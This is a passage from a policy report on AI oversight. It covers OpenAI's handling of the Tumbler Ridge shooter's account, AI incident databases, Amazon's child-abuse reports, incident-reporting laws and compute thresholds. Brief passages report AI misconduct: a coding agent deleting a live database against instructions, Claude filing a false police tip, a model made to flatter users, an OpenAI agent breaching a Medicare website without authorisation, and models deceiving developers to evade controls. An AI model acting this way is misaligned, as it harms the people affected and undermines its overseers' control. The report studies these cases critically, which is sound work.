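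A California court has combined lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

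### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers read the conversations, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local school, and died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 people injured. After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI found the killer's second account and reported it to them.

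OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had considered referring the account to the police but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new rules.

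Some OpenAI staff seem to have disagreed with the decision at the time. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees saw possible warnings of real violence in the conversations and urged leaders to tell the police. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and another 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the new allegations and OpenAI's denial.

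| Disputed question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| How serious were the conversations? | The investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | Reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning |
| Who made the decision? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators, and chief executive Sam Altman approved it | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him |
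| Did the company's image matter? | Executives put public relations ahead of public safety | Political and public relations concerns played no part |

The plaintiffs make some of these claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims they believe but can't yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision. Those documents could settle much of this dispute.

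What was missing depends on which account is right. If OpenAI's is, its decision rule was too narrow, reviewers who followed it would have made the same choice about any similar user, and a better threshold should help. If the plaintiffs are right, the experts had no authority to act on their own judgement, and the people who had it chose not to use it. A new threshold would then achieve little unless OpenAI also stopped executives from overruling referrals. The Wall Street Journal report does not settle the matter, because employees could have disagreed about a borderline case without interference from the public relations staff.

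OpenAI responded to the June warning by banning the account, which protected its service but didn't reduce the danger the person posed to others in Tumbler Ridge. Detection failed as well as the response, because the company didn't notice the person's second account despite having a system for detecting banned users who returned.

OpenAI may also have missed another chance to refer the account. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, so at least part of the revision apparently began before the shooting. If the looser rules were already in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned, including this one. O'Leary did not say when each rule changed, so this is uncertain, but anyone who lowers a threshold should recheck old cases against it.

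In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and Altman told the minister that such reassessments were under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The company also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

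The Canadian government's AI Safety Institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. In June, ministers introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

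OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. The province has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### Hindsight and false reports

Anyone who knows about the shooting will read the June conversations differently from a reviewer who saw them at the time. That reviewer saw one worrying account among an unknown number of others, and most of those users presumably never hurt anyone. Hindsight also weakens OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account, because the company wrote it knowing what the user had done.

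To judge the original threshold fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 and what their owners went on to do. If one of ten people banned for comparable conversations committed murder, the threshold was much too high, but if it was one of 50,000, the decision would be easier to defend. The reassessment Solomon requested could provide some of this information, but OpenAI has not published any results.

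Because mass killers are extremely rare, even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false reports. OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. Suppose 90 of them, or one in ten million, are planning a serious attack. If OpenAI's software and reviewers identify 90% of these people and wrongly refer only one in 100,000 other users, the police will receive 81 correct reports and about 9,000 false ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real attacker. These rates are invented, but under any plausible assumptions the share of correct reports will be low unless the reviewers make very few mistakes.

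Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a report. A phone call or a records check takes little effort, so it may be worth doing a hundred of them to find one attacker. Sending armed officers to a hundred homes would frighten many innocent people and could get someone killed. OpenAI can make a lower threshold safer by explaining in each report what the user wrote, how recently, and why the reviewers took it seriously, so that the police can choose a proportionate response.

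Police also have to filter the tips they receive. Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. A spam filter caught it before it reached detectives. Although this tip didn't come from a company's safety team, police who receive many worthless tips involving AI may start to discard or delay real ones. Direct contacts between OpenAI and the police should help, as long as OpenAI doesn't overwhelm the police with referrals.

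### The privacy of users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts, often because they don't want to tell anyone they know. If they expect the company to inform the police, some will stop. They would lose whatever benefit they got from talking, and the company would lose the chance to notice the few who are dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

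OpenAI cites privacy as one reason it refers only a small number of cases. Its rules for police requests allow it to disclose a user's data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury and that the data is needed to prevent it (OpenAI, 2025). A low threshold for referrals would stretch this exception to cover people who had only expressed anger or written violent fiction.

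The privacy objection to calling the police is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case than it first appears. OpenAI's software had already scanned the user's conversations and its staff had read them, so the user had lost much of their privacy before anyone considered calling the police. Doing so would have been a further intrusion, and a serious one, but without it the monitoring gave the town no protection beyond the ban. It is hard to justify having employees read private conversations to find a kind of warning the company will never act on.

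Companies also have options between staying silent and calling the police. OpenAI's notifications to parents reveal less than a full transcript and alert someone who probably cares about the user. Notifying a trusted contact is even less intrusive, because the user chooses that person in advance. These options suit people at risk of suicide better than people planning to attack others, because relatives may be among the targets, as two were in Tumbler Ridge.

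Solomon responded to OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", as quoted in BusinessWorld. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the law should require companies to report violent threats instead of letting them regulate themselves. A legal duty would make it harder for executives to suppress an embarrassing report. But a company that is penalized for missing a killer but not for reporting an innocent user will tend to report too much. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a clear threshold for reporting and having an independent body examine both missed cases and false reports.

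### Whether the police could have acted

A referral in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months to intervene, compared with the seconds available in Tempe. If OpenAI's information was strong enough to justify it, officers could have visited the home, contacted health services, or sought a warrant to seize any guns. Canadian courts can issue such warrants when someone is a danger to themselves or others.

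It is much less clear that they would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the future killer from earlier contacts over mental health, according to a report in The Republic. One more report might therefore have changed little, or evidence of violent thoughts might have mattered more because officers could have combined it with what they already knew. Someone could also calm down after a visit and become dangerous again within eight months.

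In its legal defence, OpenAI argued that the shooting raises questions about policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools in British Columbia (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That is true, and OpenAI was not the only organisation that might have prevented the deaths. But the police could not weigh evidence they had never seen. In the chain model, the chance that they would respond to a warning from OpenAI was zero until OpenAI sent one, however well or badly they would have responded.

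More recent figures don't show whether the new threshold has made anyone safer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of those ten. The increase may reflect greater police interest in ChatGPT after Tumbler Ridge, but in these cases the authorities approached the company. The page also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child protection, but doesn't give the number of users OpenAI referred to the police because they might hurt someone.

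Even that number would not be enough, because referrals could rise because of better judgement or more false positives. OpenAI would also need to learn from the police how many referrals they investigated, how many revealed a real danger, and how many sent officers to the home of someone who had done nothing wrong.

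## What AI incident databases and reporting duties have changed

Several organisations collect accounts of AI failures so that people who might cause similar ones can learn from them and change a product, a rule or a plan. Their databases now hold thousands of cases, but there is very little evidence of such changes. Some laws require companies to report incidents to an authority, but these authorities differ widely in what they can do with a report.

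### How the databases collect and label cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. The highest number on its home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828, which is a rough guide to its size. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's roundups, reports that it gained 148 incidents between May and July, some recent and others found by working through older news. The highest number had risen by another 210 by mid-November, which could reflect more harm, more news coverage or more time spent editing.

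The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times larger, with roughly 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software gathers news articles and uses AI to label each event as an incident, in which harm has occurred, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The total includes both, so it is not a count of accidents. Recent hazards include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres.

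AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on people to select and describe cases. It also includes disputes about ordinary algorithms and automation.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database and label each incident by cause, type of risk, severity and legal risk category. It doesn't look for new cases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these labels on ten incidents. Two expert reviewers agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers revised the instructions, one model agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse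 on others.

| Tracker | Where cases come from | Who labels them | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and news | Editors, with several optional labelling schemes | Alleged harms and near-harms |
| OECD monitor | News articles | AI | Harms and plausible future harms |
| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions | People | Incidents and controversies, including non-AI algorithms |
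| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | The same incidents, with added labels |

These collections don't readily show whether a particular failure has become less common. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a repeated failure as a new incident or as part of the old one. Two databases that answered this differently would report different recurrence rates for the same events.

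### Evidence that a published incident prevents the next one

Sidhu and colleagues don't report any test of whether a database made incidents rarer or less severe, and neither do the other 2026 papers discussed below. These papers and the databases do document that people use the records.

Some journalists use AI incident databases. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) as a default business model for criminals. Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". MIT reports that Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used its tracker. The databases therefore influence what people read about AI, which could eventually lead to safer products, but nobody seems to have traced such an effect.

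People who design safety tests can use the records more directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. In 184 of them, someone suffered a real consequence. For example, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

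Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow, so a company that relied on InjecAgent would never test for an agent that deletes a database by mistake. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused harm. The researchers already use the registry to suggest new test scenarios, but they don't report whether companies that ran broader tests had fewer failures. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if companies decide they need more testing.

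The registry also can't show whether existing safeguards work. Companies rarely announce that a safeguard has stopped an accident, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

Even a developer who wants to learn from someone else's failure may not have enough information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public reports usually omit an agent's chain of thought and other sensitive records that could explain what went wrong. They recommend that companies log what their agents do and make the logs available to investigators, along with details of the agents' design and tools. The cause can be unclear even to the company. After an April 2025 update made one of its models flatter users, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause the problem. A competitor relying on news reports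 would have had little chance of working out which changes to avoid.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily increase accountability, and that companies' responses depended heavily on who built the system and who was harmed. They accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers learn from failures, partly because news reports contain too little technical detail.

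### Who can act on a published incident

The AI Incident Database added two entries in November 2026 with very different outcomes. On 9 November, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on its first day of service. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the service until it could establish the cause. In the other case, an AI-altered advertisement for a supposed parasite remedy used a Slovenian surgeon's face and voice. The country's medical chamber, which had seen the surgeon's identity misused before, again warned the public and notified the police and two other authorities, but the advertisers were unknown.

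Toyooka ran the trial, so it could stop its bus, and it did so days before the crash appeared in the database. The medical chamber had publicised the fraud repeatedly but had no way to stop the next advertisement.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a larger scale. It uses a method from epidemic control, in which officials with incomplete data judge what phase an outbreak is in and choose measures that suit that phase. A type of AI incident might be rare, expanding or persistently common, and people may or may not have brought it under control.

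In the database's records of self-driving cars, incidents rose around fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 and returned to their earlier level within a year. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated that the risk of incidents rose in March 2022 and was still high 43 months later. They say the two differ because a few companies with government permits run self-driving cars, while anonymous people around the world have copies of deepfake software that nobody can recall.

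This explanation is plausible, but the phases depend partly on judgement. One version of the paper's rules classified the same 43 months of deepfake incidents as under control. The paper also estimates that a policy TikTok adopted in August 2020 reduced deepfake risk, while later international agreements did not. The database had very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so the estimate is weak evidence that the policy prevented anything.

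Abraham and colleagues also tested how well news-based records reflect what happens on the road. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to declare how far the cars have driven. From 2019 to early 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. When the researchers assigned phases to both series, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

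Companies must report even minor collisions, so the database may be a better guide to serious ones. Expert readers could also use it to identify when the company Cruise entered and left the California market. But a regulator who relied only on its counts would have had almost no idea whether collisions were becoming more or less frequent.

Retailers can sometimes act on published evidence faster than regulators. In November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's AI chatbot toys. Researchers at PIRG, a consumer group, had found toys that gave dangerous advice or shared sexually explicit information. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys.

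This was a quick response to the campaign, though PIRG had already included AI toys in its 2025 report. Fairplay found that a few toys were still on sale, and parents can buy others elsewhere. It is too early to know whether fewer children will be harmed. But unlike most readers of an incident database, Amazon could remove a product from its own website without waiting for a new law or the manufacturer's agreement.

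### Amazon's million reports of suspected abuse images

In another case, Amazon detected the danger, but the recipient of its reports could do nothing with them. American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes tips to the police. In 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports about images and videos in data the company had collected from the public web to train AI models.

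Amazon's software compared each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. The software flagged files that only loosely resembled known images. Amazon removed these files before training its models and reported every one.

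According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the reports from Amazon contained nothing that would let staff or police pursue a case. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, told Bloomberg that Amazon had given almost no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* criticised both Amazon and NCMEC.

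People at Amazon later reviewed the files. Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley dated 22 April that 99.60% were false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 files as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

Removing the files before training was itself a response, and it didn't depend on the clearing house. Amazon scanned billions of items, so it lost little by discarding 250 harmless files for each real one. But someone has to examine each report, so a threshold that makes sense for automatic removal can be far too low for reports to investigators. Amazon could have kept the low threshold for removal and checked each match before reporting it. That would have meant reviewing about 3,000 files a day, but Amazon eventually had to do it anyway.

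Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models have generated abuse images. This is consistent with the removal having worked, but nobody has compared the models with similar ones trained on unfiltered data.

NCMEC could not make Amazon provide better reports. Amazon told Engadget, as quoted in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would lack enough detail to act on, and that it had kept the channel separate so that they wouldn't make its other reports less useful. But by April 2026, Amazon had given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed files. At least some of the missing information was therefore recoverable, and investigators might have been able to use it months earlier.

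Amazon also promised to include more detail in future reports and changed its software to produce fewer false positives. It took these steps after Bloomberg's investigation in January and a letter from Grassley in early April. Public criticism probably helped, though Amazon and the clearing house were also discussing the problem privately. Amazon helps fund the clearing house and has a seat on its board, which may have made both less inclined to argue in public.

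The reports also misled people trying to understand the problem. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that the clearing house had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Amazon's reports contained no AI-generated images, but the article's headline was about such images flooding the internet, and the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading quickly. The misunderstanding lasted six months, and it arose because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons.

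Reports from companies other than Amazon were generally more useful. McNulty told Bloomberg that they included details the clearing house could pass to the police. But the clearing house also received more than 133,000 AI-related reports from these companies that did not contain enough information to tell how anyone had used the technology.

### What the recipients of mandatory reports can do

A legal duty can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended online companies' reporting duties to child sex trafficking. Their reports about it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children considers the higher figure a more realistic reflection of the problem. These figures don't show how many more children the police found.

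The new AI laws could have the same weakness if recipients can do little in response to a report. The table compares their main reporting duties with the American rules for automated driving.

| Duty | Deadline for reporting | Who receives reports | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authorities | Investigate, require a fix, withdraw or recall the system |
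| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | The office can collect and summarise reports; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Oversee developers' compliance; the attorney general can seek penalties |
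| Federal crash reports | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many others | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Investigate, order a recall, seek penalties |

The European authorities will have much stronger powers than the American states. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, investigate it and correct the problem. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, so on paper the law pairs monitoring with the capacity to intervene.

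Evidence on whether Article 73's reporting duty works will take time to emerge. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027. Article 73 applies only to those systems, so any delay also postpones the evidence. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, which gained powers in August 2026 to fine them and restrict their models.

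California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to make a developer suspend a model. A company that reports an incident on time has met its reporting duty, even if it keeps running the same model. The police can respond to an imminent danger, but may have no way to switch off a system running in a distant data centre. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Its new office will specialise in AI, which could help it understand the reports, but it will also have to rely mainly on penalties for non-compliance.

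The definitions also leave out many harms. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so the shooting in Tumbler Ridge would probably not have qualified. SB 53 does cover one important kind of near miss, because developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Article 73, by contrast, applies only after harm has occurred.

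With deadlines like these, the reports are mainly useful for preventing repeat incidents, and only if the recipient can change the system or warn other companies that use a similar one. Mengesha and colleagues find that the state laws do not require public disclosure, and that nobody has to combine or publish the reports sent to different parts of the EU. California's office will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. A developer could therefore repeat a competitor's mistake months after the state received a detailed report about it.

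### Crash reports and recalls

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. NHTSA can also investigate vehicle defects and order recalls, so it can act on the reports it receives.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can punish a company for sending an incomplete report. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's early reports to the agency left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had no comparable power when Amazon sent it reports without the necessary details.

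Waymo's recall over school buses is a good test of these powers. American drivers must stop when a school bus displays flashing lights and a stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a video showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 violations by Waymo taxis between August and late November.

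Crash reports could not have revealed this problem because the taxis hadn't hit anyone. The evidence came from a bystander's video and the school district's cameras. The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, and the district had no authority over its operations.

Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, within three months of the video. It acted voluntarily, but it knew that NHTSA was investigating and could order a recall, so those powers probably mattered even though NHTSA did not have to use them. The remedy did not fully fix the problem. The district reported more violations after the update, including some in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation that month.

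NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which drivers may have been using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

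In both cases, someone kept collecting reports, so NHTSA or another body could check whether the fix had worked. Monitoring after a recall is easier to justify than monitoring alone, because the regulator can demand another remedy if the first one fails. Neither case shows how many crashes the recalls prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar cars with and without the update, adjusting for distance driven.

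### The case for collecting reports first

Governments may not know what powers they need until they have seen what goes wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that reports of harm can help regulators use and update powers they already have. For example, a health regulator might discover that it can already deal with a faulty medical chatbot. If no regulator has authority over a particular problem, the reports can show legislators that gap in the law.

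In Australia, a recent AI incident led to plans for new powers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a government website for Medicare, the public health insurance system, without authorisation. In November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). It also plans to make companies report AI breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The plans follow 18 recommendations that the government has backed (Ofonagoro, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, 2026).

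But the Australian government was persuaded by a single breach of its own website, so the case doesn't show that a large collection of incidents would have the same effect. The regulator also can't prevent anything until it is set up.

Collecting reports early can also help people agree on definitions and decide what a report should contain. Legislators are less likely to write a useful form if they have never used one, and it is better to discover a form's problems with a small number of reports than with a million. NCMEC's single box for generative AI turned out to be too vague, and the clearing house is now redesigning its systems to accept more specific reports.

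The main weakness of this argument is that collecting reports doesn't guarantee anyone will study them. Researchers have rarely followed up the suspected drug side effects published in medical journals, and AI incident reports could be similarly neglected. Bad data can also lead to bad laws, as nearly happened with the confusion over Amazon's reports. And legislators may treat the reporting system as their solution and lose interest in giving anyone the power to act.

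A government can limit these risks before it has a complete set of powers. It could name an official who must review each serious report, set a date for deciding whether new powers are needed, and share the technical lessons with other developers. It should also require companies to state what the recipient could do with the information, since a report that nobody can use mostly creates work.

Editors of incident databases could test how useful the databases are at fairly low cost. After a new incident, they could identify companies whose products might have the same fault, then send the details and a suggested fix to a randomly chosen half of them. Researchers could later test all the products for the fault. The experiments with the owners of vulnerable servers used much the same design. If the fault was dangerous, the editors would have to warn the other half soon afterwards.

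## Compute reporting and capability thresholds

Governments receive incident reports after something has gone wrong. Compute reporting can give them months of warning, because a developer must decide how much computation to use before it starts training a model. Nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it is at least partly trained.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European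 Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that American rules have used.

Officials can roughly check the compute a company reports against its hardware. A typical AI chip of 2024, running at 40% of its top speed, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

More computation generally makes a model more capable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, which is below an American threshold of 10^26. By the rule of thumb above, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model behind R1, which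 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that governments be ready to replace the metric as well as update the cutoff. A compute threshold is easiest to defend as a way to choose which models to examine.

### What Washington could do with a report

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) created the first American reporting requirement in October 2023. It covered large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

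The Commerce Department proposed rules in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. Developers would have had to report every quarter on their recent training and their plans for the next six months. They would also have had to disclose how they protected their models from theft and the results of tests for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The department could have asked them further questions, which they would have had to answer, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds.

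The department planned to use the reports to decide whether to invest in the defence industry, which models the military could rely on, and whether companies had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. The rule relied on a law that lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Suppose a company had reported that it would start training a model in three months, and officials thought the model would be dangerous. They could have questioned its executives under oath and inspected its data centre, but the rule gave them no way to stop the training. Other laws might have let them stop it in an emergency, but the rule included no guidance on when to use those laws.

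President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the department had finished the rule. The department had received some information through a mandatory survey it sent developers in January 2024, but the answers were confidential. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Opponents therefore attacked the reporting duty partly because further powers might follow it, although the duty itself never included those powers.

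The administration changed course after Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model Mythos, which CIO Dive says upended the White House's thinking on AI. In June 2026, Trump signed a new order that asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify, so coverage now depends on what a model can do. Participation is voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order prohibits licensing or preclearance, and that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

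The order partly pairs monitoring with the capacity to intervene. Agencies that learn of a new hacking ability can strengthen their own networks before criminals get it, but they can't make the developer delay the release. The Congressional Research Service also points out that developers can decline to take part and that the order relies on existing budgets. The Treasury, which leads a new clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

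However, the government could evidently intervene in at least one case. The same paper mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. But the June order gave other developers no rule for predicting when officials might intervene again.

### What Brussels can do

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole European market, though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This partly solves the problem, revealed by DeepSeek's efficiency, that a capable model can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

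After notifying the Commission, a developer must test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to add safeguards. If these measures are not enough, the Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

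| Regime | What triggers it | What the government can do next | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule | 10^26 operations | Ask questions, inspect, plan its own spending | Revoked; rule never completed |
| US order of June 2026 | A classified test of cyber abilities | Examine the model and strengthen other defences | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Seek penalties for breaking the law | In force since January 2026 |
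| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Evaluate, require safeguards, restrict, withdraw, fine | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The European regime comes closest to giving the recipient of a compute report a complete response channel. Its main weakness is its limited geographical reach. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, and the threat of losing European customers may change how a company trains it. But if a developer in Texas uses a dangerous model only internally, the Commission has nothing to withdraw from the European market.

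The enforcement powers are also too new to judge. They were four months old at the start of December 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Checking where the chips went

Governments can also monitor computation by tracking the chips that perform it. The United States requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to many countries. American officials can visit a buyer to check that it still has the chips.

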